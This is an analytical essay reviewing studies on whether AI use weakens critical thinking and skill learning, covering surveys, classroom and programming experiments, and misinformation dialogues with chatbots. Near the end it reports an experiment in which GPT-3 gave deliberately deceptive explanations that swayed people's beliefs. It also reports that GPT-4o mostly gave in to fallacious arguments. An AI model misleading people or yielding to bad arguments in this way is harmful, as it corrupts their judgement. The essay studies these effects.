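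Students who used AI one standard deviation more than average scored 0.41 standard deviations lower on critical thinking and 0.66 lower on reflection. The link with wanting to understand was weaker, at −0.21. The paper's confidence interval for this last figure, 0.09 to 0.34, has the wrong sign, presumably by mistake. More experience with AI didn't protect students, and those who were keener on technology, more comfortable with risk and more confident with computers were more prone to disengage. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding about self-confidence, because being good with computers is different from knowing the subject well enough to challenge an answer.

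These are large associations for a survey. But the students rated both their AI use and their thinking in one sitting, and someone who feels guilty about using ChatGPT may rate themselves lower on everything else. Wanting to understand was also almost unrelated to critical thinking, which is odd if both are part of the same intellectual engagement. The researchers describe their results as associations, although in the abstract they ask about AI's "persistent effects".

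Lau and colleagues, whose scale measures how critically people use AI, found the opposite pattern, with more frequent users reporting more critical thinking about it. Frequent users may have learned where chatbots go wrong, or they may have more opportunities to check. The two results are compatible, because someone could scrutinise every chatbot answer and still reflect less on their coursework. But whether a study finds that heavy users think more or less critically could depend on its questionnaire.

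| Survey | What people reported about themselves | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Critical thinking on each task, effort, confidence | Nothing |
| Gerlich | AI use, offloading, critical thinking | Nothing |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | AI use, trust, habits of thought | Nothing |
| Lau and colleagues | AI use, habits of checking AI | Accuracy in judging a chatbot's claims, in one of six studies |

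### Asking the same people again

Repeated surveys can at least show change. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year, during which their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the average was still near the bottom of the scale. Both positive and negative attitudes to AI weakened over the same period.

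People can depend on AI without losing skill, a distinction that *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) blurs by describing falling confidence as "skill erosion". Over its three survey waves, the share of participants confident that they could verify answers to simple problems fell from 100% to 86.4%, while confidence in solving such problems alone stayed above 95%. Some participants may have become worse at checking. Others may have discovered how hard it is to check an AI's answer, in which case their lower confidence was an improvement. The final percentages for simple and complex problems all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 22, so the fall may reflect only about three people.

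*A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* used a stronger design. It measured employees' dependence on AI at the start of a year and their engagement with work at the end, controlling for their initial engagement. This helps establish which came first. The same design with a reasoning test instead of the engagement questionnaire would be much more informative about critical thinking.

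### People who check AI at work

People who check AI output at work are closer to the situation that an AI critic creates. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) followed cancer-care professionals who used and checked AI-made plans over a year. They said they had become worse at planning by hand and at checking quality, and one compared the skill to a shrinking muscle. A physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." The physicist still checked and found things to object to, but had less confidence in the objections. A survey that asked only how often people check would not detect this loss of confidence.

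The study calls the loss "demonstrable deskilling", but its evidence is mostly the professionals' own accounts, plus an informal exercise done without AI. This evidence is useful for suggesting what might be going wrong, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much skill anyone lost.

Junior programmers give a more mixed account. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers, who said that because of AI, they now asked senior colleagues whether an answer was correct rather than how to do something. They thought that being a good programmer now depended more on evaluating code than on writing it. Several habits helped them stay in control, including refusing to use code they didn't understand and continuing to practise without AI. They also tended to say that junior developers in general depended on AI but that they themselves did not. They can't all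 be exceptions, so surveys that ask people about their own dependence may underestimate it.

Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) reported both gains and losses. Some used AI to learn about unfamiliar technologies in job descriptions, but some junior recruiters came to fear parts of the job or feel unable to do them. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who temporarily gave up language models, every participant said using the models had hindered their skills. One doubted they could do a task at all without AI. Feeling unable to do something is a real harm, but people who have just lost a convenient tool may underestimate how well they would cope after a week.

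### Why AI use and weaker thinking might go together

AI use may weaken thinking, as the press coverage assumes. People who get answers without working for them practise less, and may come to feel that effort isn't worth it. The cancer-care professionals' accounts fit this explanation. The students' answers do too, but they would look much the same if weaker thinking led to more AI use.

People who already think less critically may also choose to use AI more. *Borrowed or kept?* cites research in which students with weaker critical-thinking dispositions relied on AI more readily. Deadlines can also increase reliance on AI without any change in a person's ability. A salesperson in Lee and colleagues' survey used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to think about the results. *Offloading Score* (2026), which measures how programmers divide mental work between themselves and an AI tool,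 found that they relied on the tool more when time was short, with an average score of 0.451 compared with 0.308 when it was not.

Easy tasks are another possible cause, because they give people good reason both to trust the AI and to put in little effort. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 55 people said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial. Suppose a worker does 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and thinks critically about 20% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones, regardless of how much they trust the AI. If they are confident in the AI on 40 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones, they will think critically about 32% of the tasks where they are confident in it and 68% of the rest.

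| | Easy tasks with critical thinking | Hard tasks with critical thinking | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in the AI | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Not confident | 2 of 10 (20%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Across all tasks, workers think critically less than half as often when they are confident in the AI, although confidence has no effect at all. Lee and colleagues accounted for the type of task (creation, information or advice) and people's confidence in doing it themselves, but did not directly measure the task's difficulty or importance.

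These explanations can all be true at once, and they can reinforce each other. A busy student might use AI for easy homework, get less practice and then need AI for harder homework. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a similar loop, which they call a "cognitive debt cycle". Researchers would need different data to test each part of it:

- To find out whether AI use weakens thinking, they could run a randomised experiment that ends with a test without AI.
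- To find out whether weaker or busier thinkers choose AI, they could test people's reasoning and record their workload before they get access, then see who uses it most.
- To find out how much easy tasks explain, they could have independent judges rate each task's difficulty and stakes, then compare equally demanding tasks done with and without AI.

Lee and colleagues' existing data could help a little, because each person described several tasks. Researchers could compare each person's tasks only with one another, which would remove lasting differences between people, such as how reflective they are. The published model mixes those comparisons with comparisons between people. If the link with confidence in the AI remained, stable differences between workers could not explain it, though differences in how easy the tasks were still could.

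Future surveys also need to measure what people use AI for, not just how often they use it. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, points out that two people can each consult AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to generate a core argument. Most of these surveys would not distinguish either of them from someone who asks for objections to a finished draft.

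## How do people perform when AI help is taken away?

Randomised experiments that end with a test without AI can show cause and effect, which surveys can't. Most have used AI that gives answers, and hardly any isolate the effect of AI critique. They are still relevant to AI critique because they show what happens when AI does the work that a critic would leave to the person.

The results are mixed. People who had used AI for fractions, school maths or programming mostly did worse without it than people who had never had it. People who had used it to write cover letters or to learn about unfamiliar technologies did better, in one case even a week later.

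### Ten minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on 1,222 American adults. In the first two, everyone worked through about a dozen fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

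In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the group that had worked alone solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them (20% versus 11%).

That gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by asking it for answers. As a result, they dropped 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. Suppose the dropped controls would have solved 10% of the final problems, which is plausible because most of them had solved at most two practice problems. Including them would lower the control group's average to about 57%, and the gap would nearly disappear.

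The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and using the results to decide whom to drop. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. This gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019), but it amounts to about one extra failed problem for every five or six people. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner therefore comes mainly from the other two experiments.

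One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also a practice problem. The control group had already tried it alone, and had seen the solution if they got it wrong. So part of their advantage may come from remembering that problem.

The results also don't show that anyone got worse at fractions. People who mostly asked the AI for answers scored 11 points lower at the end than on the three easy problems at the start, but two of the final problems were harder. The simplest explanation for the difference between the groups is that the control group had just spent ten minutes practising and most of the AI group hadn't.

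The 27% of the AI group who said they asked mainly for hints or clarification solved 76% of the final problems, about the same as the control group. The 61% who asked mainly for answers solved 65%. The remaining 12%, who said they didn't use the AI at all, solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, even though both had worked alone. Those who chose not to use the AI were presumably keener or better at fractions, although the groups' scores on the three easy problems didn't differ significantly. Because people chose how to use the AI, these results don't show that asking for hints is safe.

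The third experiment comes closest to testing critical thinking. Participants read two short texts by authors who disagreed, and chose how the second author would respond to the first. In one question, the first author is excited about self-healing concrete for road bridges, and the second doubts that the chemistry would work away from seawater. After five questions with AI available, people answered 76% of the final three correctly without it, compared with 89% in the control group. They also skipped more questions (8% compared with 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip).

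This loss is bigger than the one in the second fractions experiment, and it occurred on a task that involves evaluating arguments. But the analysis covers only 168 people, and the control group had a sidebar of reading tips during practice, including advice to look for the one detail that makes an answer wrong. The AI group may therefore have missed a little teaching as well as some practice.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

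*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of GPT-4 in maths lessons for nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions. A third group had only their notes and textbook. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023 across about fifty classes, with four 90-minute sessions.

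The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group during practice, but 17% lower once it was taken away. These percentages are relative, so 17% lower means an average of about 50 marks instead of 60. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher during practice, and the hints largely prevented the later loss.

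The hint-giving chatbot greatly raised pupils' practice scores, but their exam results suggest that it taught them about as much as a textbook. This is still better evidence for hints than the fractions experiment, because the researchers decided at random who got which chatbot. Bastani and colleagues say that pupils with the ordinary version used it as a "crutch". Hints and critiques both leave some of the work to the pupil, though a pupil can ask for a hint before trying anything.

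### Programmers and puzzle solvers

Adults learning skills for work can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

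The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill people need to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people learn from getting stuck. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them alone, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

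| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% |

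The last row is the closest to AI critique, and it has the lowest score, so making your own attempt and having AI check it doesn't guarantee that you learn anything. But the row covers only four people, the AI supplied fixes as well as criticism, and programmers who are struggling have more reason to ask for checks. The paper reports only nine debugging queries in the whole experiment.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) adds a delayed test. The 26 people who programmed without AI did better on a quiz about the material than the 29 who had it, both immediately and 48 hours later. For one question, they had to recall a line of their own code. Immediately after programming, 85% of those without AI and 48% of those with it did so accurately. Two days later the figures were closer, at 65% and 45%, but 41% of the AI group could recall nothing, against 4% of the others.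 Recalling a line of code is a poor measure of programming skill, though, and people can't be expected to remember a line they never wrote.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker effects in an experiment where 124 people solved logic puzzles, using five clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle, some could have a simulated AI reveal the correct position of one object in exchange for a small penalty, which varied by group. In the final test without AI, all groups were equally accurate. People who had been offered help at the lower penalty took longer, at 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for people who had never had AI. They also seemed to have improved less on a measure that combined speed and accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. Many people had little exposure to the AI, since 33 of the 82 with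 access never used it.

Participants who spent a larger share of the middle phase working alone improved more, while how often they asked for help made no apparent difference. Someone who thinks for two minutes before asking may learn more than someone who asks at once. But nobody assigned participants to think for longer, so perhaps more motivated people both think longer and learn more.

### Gains that lasted a day or a week

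*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found a clear benefit from practising with an AI tool that did nearly all the writing. The study gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". One group then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter alone, another practised with a tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the principles, and a third didn't practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI.

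Those who had practised with AI later wrote better letters without help than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, which puts the average person in the AI group ahead of about 65% of the other group. The next day, again without AI, the difference was 0.41. The AI group had also put in less effort, typing about a quarter as much. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted the opposite result.

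GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so people who had picked up the tool's style would tend to score well. The difference was smaller when human readers chose which of two applicants to interview. They picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from the group that practised alone 50% of the time.

In a further experiment, people who only read an AI-written example improved as much as people who practised with the tool, so the improvement seems to have come from the example. The AI tool also worked about as well as help from 49 professional editors, who gave people written comments and a rewritten letter. GPT-4o rated the AI group's later letters slightly higher, and human readers had no preference.

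Practising alone turned out to be a weak comparison, though, because a day later people who had done so wrote no better than people who hadn't practised at all. Everyone who practised, including those who worked alone, also saw one AI-generated suggestion for improvement afterwards. One suggestion after four minutes of work is a limited test of AI critique, but it clearly didn't help much.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used a longer task and a longer delay before the final test. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and they used it mostly to get answers and explanations. All the students took a test without AI straight afterwards, and 204 came back about a week later for another test and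 a new essay.

The control group got 56.3% of the questions right on the first test, and students with access to AI did 6.7 points better. A week later the control group got 49.5%, and the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. A mix of human and AI graders also found the AI group's new essays clearer and more relevant to the question. They rated these essays higher overall too, but that difference could be due to chance. The essays required some analysis, such as deciding which of three barriers to carbon capture matters most.

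Cheating may explain some of the gain on the first test. Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for up to a third of the gain. The later test is therefore stronger evidence. A bigger limitation is that both groups spent about 33 minutes learning because they had little else to do in the lab, whereas a student at home might use AI to finish in ten minutes and stop there. The weakest students also gained very little.

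Students who used ChatGPT to explain things kept more of their advantage than those who had it write for them, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. Even the students who had ChatGPT write for them didn't clearly do worse than students without AI.

Evidence from novice workers is also encouraging. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), which found that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents learn. Part of the evidence comes from software outages, when agents who had used the assistant's suggested replies had to manage without them and still worked faster than they used to. The outages weren't randomised, but they showed how agents performed in their real jobs after months of use. But Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton". It helped consultants without technical backgrounds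 do data science, and they lost that ability when the AI was taken away.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average learning gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The tools tested range from chatbots that do the exercise to purpose-built tutors, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular tool. For instance, the estimate for the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish school is −0.19.

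### What separates the losses from the gains

| Experiment | What the AI provided | What the comparison group did | AI group's later result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Answers or hints on request | Solved problems and saw corrections | Worse immediately |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Answers on request | Practised with notes and textbook | Worse |
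| Bastani and colleagues, guided chatbot | Hints | Practised with notes and textbook | About the same |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code or explanations on request | Wrote code and fixed errors | Worse immediately |
| Wu and colleagues | One correct position per request | Solved puzzles and saw solutions | Equally accurate, slower if help was cheap |
| Lira and colleagues | A rewritten letter | Rewrote the letter alone | Better immediately and a day later |
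| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations or drafts on request | Read, searched the web and wrote | Better immediately and a week later |

The results for fractions, school maths and programming fit the explanation that people learn when they attempt a task themselves and don't when AI attempts it for them. The cover letter results don't fit it, because people learned just as much from reading an example as from practising with the tool.

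Whether the AI's answer shows how to do the task seems to matter at least as much. If someone asks for 3/4 ÷ 1/2 and the AI replies "3/2", they learn nothing about how to divide fractions. But a good cover letter shows how to write one, because anybody can see the short sentences and clear layout. Lira and colleagues make this point, and doubt that a bare answer in maths or programming would teach as much. Explanations may be useful for the same reason, and they were what Contractor and Reyes's students most often asked ChatGPT for.

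The form of an AI's criticism could therefore matter a lot. A writer learns little from "Your third paragraph is weak," but more from "Your third paragraph assumes that the people in the trial resemble your readers," which identifies a kind of mistake to look for elsewhere. If the AI rewrites the paragraph, the writer could learn from the example or paste it in without reading it.

The result also depends on what the comparison group does. People practising fractions alone saw the right answer whenever they made a mistake, and programmers working alone got error messages, so both groups got useful practice without AI. People rewriting cover letters alone got much less feedback. The same AI tool could go from looking helpful to looking harmful if the comparison group had better practice.

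Participants also had different reasons to learn. Those in Lira and colleagues' study knew that they would be tested without AI and could earn money for doing well. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish the tasks as fast as possible, and Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount regardless of how well they did. Someone who only wants to get through the problems will use AI differently from someone who expects to need the skill later, and most office work is probably closer to the first situation.

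The timing of the test doesn't explain why some experiments found gains and others losses, because both studies with lasting gains also found them immediately. But timing does affect what we can conclude from the fractions experiments, where the control group was warmed up for the final problems and the AI group was not. The control group's advantage might be gone by the next morning, or it might reflect real learning. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for even a few hours.

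None of these experiments varied all the factors separately, so it's hard to say how much each one contributes. The Turkish trial comes closest, since both chatbots used the same model and differed mainly in what they revealed.

### From minutes to years

We can't estimate the effect of a year of working with AI by scaling up a six-point gap measured after ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest one way the effect could build up, though they didn't test it. If AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take less time, so that working alone feels harder and they turn to AI more often. The effect could also shrink, for example if people who fail an exam after relying on a chatbot start using it differently.

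These experiments also mostly involved people who were learning something, so they are better evidence about skills that people never acquire than about skills they lose. Adults who last did fractions at school may be rusty, but ten minutes with a chatbot won't have erased what they knew. An experienced editor who starts using an AI critic is in a different position from a programmer new to Trio, so the colonoscopy study is more relevant to the editor, despite its weaker design.

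AI also saves time. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, the AI group spent 5.9 minutes on one task, while the other group spent 11.4. Someone who used the spare five minutes to practise might catch up, and over a year those minutes would add up to a lot of practice, but people could also spend them on other things.

Longer studies are beginning to appear. Contractor and Reyes cite Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who found that AI raised students' homework marks but lowered their exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who did their homework suspiciously fast and well. Contractor and Reyes also include a 12-week chess trial, which is long for this field, in their pool of related research.

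*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. They practised on the website Codeforces, which doesn't enforce limits on AI, and Yao linked their records there to international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one of them builds skill, and that the supervised qualifying rounds tend to select that one. The records fit this account. But the programmers chose how to practise, and those who were already strong may have had less reason to let AI do the work for them.

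## Do discussions with an AI teach people to judge claims?

Discussing a claim with an AI can correct a person's belief about it without making them better at judging the next claim. Suppose someone believes a fake photograph of a riot is real until a chatbot tells them that no newspaper reported a riot in that city. They now know the photograph is fake, but they may not think to look for newspaper reports the next time a picture surprises them.

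In most of the experiments with fractions, code and cover letters, AI did the task for people. When people discuss a claim with an AI, they often judge the claim first, and the AI responds to their judgement. This is closer to AI critique, although the AI often also supplies the right answer.

In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot replied with counter-evidence tailored to those reasons. Their belief fell by about a fifth, and the reduction lasted. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without counter-evidence, so people seem to have responded to the facts and not just the chatbot's manner. But being given the facts about one theory doesn't necessarily teach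 people how to look for the facts about another.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) cite research in which lessons on common fallacies made people better at detecting fake news. They wanted to know whether discussions with an AI would do the same.

### A month of arguing about the news

The study's 67 participants, all from the United States or Britain, completed three sessions two weeks apart. They judged news pictures with headlines, half of them real and half AI-generated. One real picture showed the wreckage of an airliner in a hangar on Long Island, and one fake showed a gathering of the World Economic Forum.

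In each session, people first judged four items alone, saying whether each was real or fake and how sure they were. They then discussed each item for up to nine rounds with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could search the web and examine the picture. The chatbot used evidence to argue against wrong judgements, and it supported correct ones. After rating the same four items again, people judged four new ones without the AI.

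| What people judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four items at the start of a session, without AI | 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (could be chance) |
| The same four items after discussing them | 22.4, 15.3 and 26.1 points higher than before the discussion, in weeks 0, 2 and 4 |
| Four new items at the end of a session, without AI | 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 |
| The fake ones among those new items | About 26 points lower |
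| The real ones among those new items | About 3 points lower (could be chance) |

The chatbot was very good at correcting people. Those who started out wrong changed their answer in 81% of discussions, and those who started out right kept theirs in 99%, for an average gain of 21 points.

Both tests without AI used unfamiliar items, but scores clearly declined only on the test at the end of the session. People took the test at the start after two weeks without the chatbot, so their scores reflect what they had kept from earlier sessions. They took the test at the end after spending much of a 40-minute session discussing their answers with it. If people had lost the ability to spot fakes, both scores should have fallen. A decline only at the end suggests a temporary cause, such as tiredness or a habit of waiting for the AI's verdict. Rani and colleagues favour this kind of explanation and think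 people partly recovered between sessions.

However, the two declines may not differ. The gap between them is 8.5 points, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 12 points if we treat the tests as independent. People may have become somewhat worse on both tests. Neither test gives any sign that a month of discussions made people better at spotting fakes. But the abstract's warning that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities" is too strong, since the decline is clear only in the minutes after people used the AI.

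### Could something else explain the decline?

The study had no comparison group that judged the news without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. People might have got worse anyway as the task became dull, especially since their pay didn't depend on accuracy. But accuracy on real items barely changed. It would have fallen if bored people had guessed more, and risen if people had simply called more items real.

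More convincing fakes in week 4 could explain the pattern. The researchers picked items at random and gave everyone equal numbers of real and fake ones, but they don't describe any step to make the items equally hard from week to week. There were only 49 items, so a few unusually good fakes could have affected the results. The researchers could have controlled for this simply by giving half the participants one set of items in week 0 and another in week 4, and giving the other half the same sets in reverse order.

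Each person also judged very few items. A decline of 15.3 points means the average person got about 0.6 fewer items right out of four. A decline of that size across 67 people is unlikely to be chance, but four items are far too few to tell whether any particular person got better or worse. The reported totals are also puzzling. If 67 people each gave 36 ratings, there should be 2,412 ratings, but the paper reports 4,536.

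Of the 105 people who joined the study, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. The decline can't be due to a change in who took the test, because the same 67 people took it every time. But the dropouts and exclusions make the results a poorer guide to people who find such discussions tedious enough to quit.

The researchers began with 55 items and removed the six that their AI system misjudged. The chatbot was therefore meant to argue only for the truth, which makes the 21-point gain a best case. The rates at which people changed their answers imply that they were right about 73% of the time before a discussion and 94% afterwards. If the six items had stayed in and people had followed the chatbot's wrong verdicts as readily as its right ones, accuracy after a discussion would have been about 85%, and the gain about 13 points. This assumption is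 plausible, since Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers.

### Which conversations went with better judgement

Rani and colleagues used a language model to label the conversations for 21 tactics, then checked which tactics correlated with people's accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions, such as asking what details the person could verify, looked most promising. They correlated with higher accuracy on the items people judged alone at the start of a session (0.46) and on the new items at the end (0.29). They also correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the discussion, though that could be chance. When the AI gave away the answer at the start of a conversation, people tended to have been less accurate on the items they judged before it (−0.31).

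MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, the team's own summary for general readers, takes this as a sign that AI should guide people through the reasoning instead of handing them answers. That may be right, but the chatbot's instructions alone could have produced some of these correlations by making the conversations depend on how accurate people already were. The chatbot argued with people who were wrong and agreed with those who were right. Someone already good at spotting fakes would have needed less correcting, which may have left more room for questions.

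The sample is also small. The published counts imply that each correlation rests on 48 cases. With up to 21 tactics and three measures of accuracy, about three correlations would look significant by chance.

People tended to do worse on the new items after the AI asked how confident they were (−0.42). Accuracy during the discussion also tended to be much lower when the AI played devil's advocate (−0.56), although this happened in only six cases. These results are weak grounds for giving up on AI that challenges people, but they suggest that the kind of challenge matters.

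Judging by keywords, people also agreed with the AI more often over the month (28.5% in week 4, up from 20.9%), while the AI questioned them less (25.7%, down from 36.0%). If guiding questions help people learn, participants got less of that help over time.

Participants' impressions were more favourable than their scores. Eighteen of the 67 started out sceptical of the AI and became more confident in it, and one said it had taught them to cross-check a story against several sources. That is a good habit, but it may not improve people's scores when they have to judge a picture and a headline by eye. Another participant noted that the chatbot did the cross-checking, "so I was fairly passive in this process". The researchers use that person's comments as examples of both a group that grew sceptical of the AI and a group that grew dependent on it, so their categories are hard to rely on.

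### Explaining a flaw or asking about it

In an earlier experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got an explanation from an AI system that was always correct, and others got a question from the AI that pointed towards the same information. This is a fairly clear example of AI critique, although the AI was criticising other people's arguments, not the participants' own.

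Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, reproduces one of the items. The statement is that governments can't bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain eventually repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill shows that no other government action could work.

People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed arguments than people who got explanations or no feedback. The only percentages available are second-hand, from Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!*, and cover a single argument, which blamed violent video games for aggression because one player had stabbed another. Half of the participants accepted this as logical when they saw it as a statement, whereas 70% spotted the flaw when the AI turned it into a question. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical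 Thinking* reports that the questions also made people keener to check other sources, so they may have affected people's willingness to think critically as well as their accuracy.

Questions worked better than explanations, even though the explanations were always correct. Anyone who followed the explanations would have got everything right, so some people must have ignored or rejected them. Perhaps people resist being told what to think about divisive subjects. Smith School of Business' *Can this new way to fight misinformation work?* describes researchers with a similar idea, who gave people evidence relevant to a news claim without saying whether the claim was true, hoping not to make them defensive.

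Questions might also help because they leave some of the reasoning to the person. Someone can read an explanation without comparing it with the argument, but to answer the question about the Equality Bill they have to consider whether one failure proves a general rule. They can ask the same thing about the video games, or about a diet that didn't work for a friend. In Trattner's model of learning to verify claims, checks like this strengthen a person's memory of a rule.

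However, the AI's question "Does it follow?" is also a strong hint that the answer is no. Someone who notices this could do well without much thought, unless the AI asks similar questions about sound arguments. People who become suspicious of everything also catch more flaws, so a good test has to count the sound arguments they wrongly reject.

The bigger limitation is that people judged each statement with the AI's question in front of them. The experiment therefore measured how well they did with help, and didn't test whether they would ask themselves such questions a week later without the AI.

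An AI's questions can also change people's beliefs. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 people, in which an AI prompted some of them to explain the arguments for their views on contested American policies. In the first experiment, this moderated extreme positions on a gun regulation more than reflective writing or help with grammar did. But a more moderate view isn't necessarily better reasoned, so we can infer little from this result about whether anyone learned to evaluate arguments.

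### Making a better tutor

An ordinary chatbot may not be good at teaching people to spot fallacies, because it gives in too easily. This can teach people that their bad arguments work. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o tutor simulated students who defended a fallacious argument. According to an automated judge, GPT-4o stuck to its position in only 9% of 1,000 conversations.

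Shi and colleagues built a tutor that splits an argument into a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumption that connects the two. For example, a student might say that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in scandals. This argument wrongly assumes that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. The tutor asks for evidence if the student hasn't given any, then challenges the assumption, and offers a full rebuttal only once the student has made a complete argument. A separate AI check makes the tutor rewrite replies that stray from the chosen approach. The tutor stuck to its position in 88% of simulated conversations.

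Twenty people then debated with both the new tutor and a plain chatbot, for five to ten rounds each. They rated the new tutor more helpful for understanding fallacies, at 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.35 for the chatbot. But the researchers didn't test whether anyone could find a fallacy in a new argument afterwards. That matters because some participants in the news study also felt that the AI had taught them something.

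Explanations can teach too, if they address the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary AI explanations with ones that set the AI's reasoning beside a likely human answer. The contrasting explanations improved people's decision-making skills more, without making their decisions less accurate. Showing people where their reasoning goes wrong may therefore matter more than whether the AI asks questions or gives explanations. The chatbot in the news study also responded to people's reasons, but mainly with facts about the item they were discussing, which are little help in judging a different one.

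### When the AI argues for the wrong answer

The AI in both the news study and the question experiment was reliably right, by selection or by design. Real AI critics make mistakes, and a mistaken explanation can do more damage than a mistaken verdict. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 589 Americans. Participants rated the truth of 20 statements from 1 to 5, saw an AI's feedback on each, and could then change their rating. Some saw only verdicts, while others also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an older language model. The feedback was sometimes deceptive.

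When the AI called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Belief changed more when the AI called a true headline false. It fell by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The difference may be partly because honest explanations often confirm what people already think, so their ratings have less room to change.

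People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has the kind of puzzle that Shaw and Nave used, were not measurably better protected from deceptive explanations. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they were overconfident.

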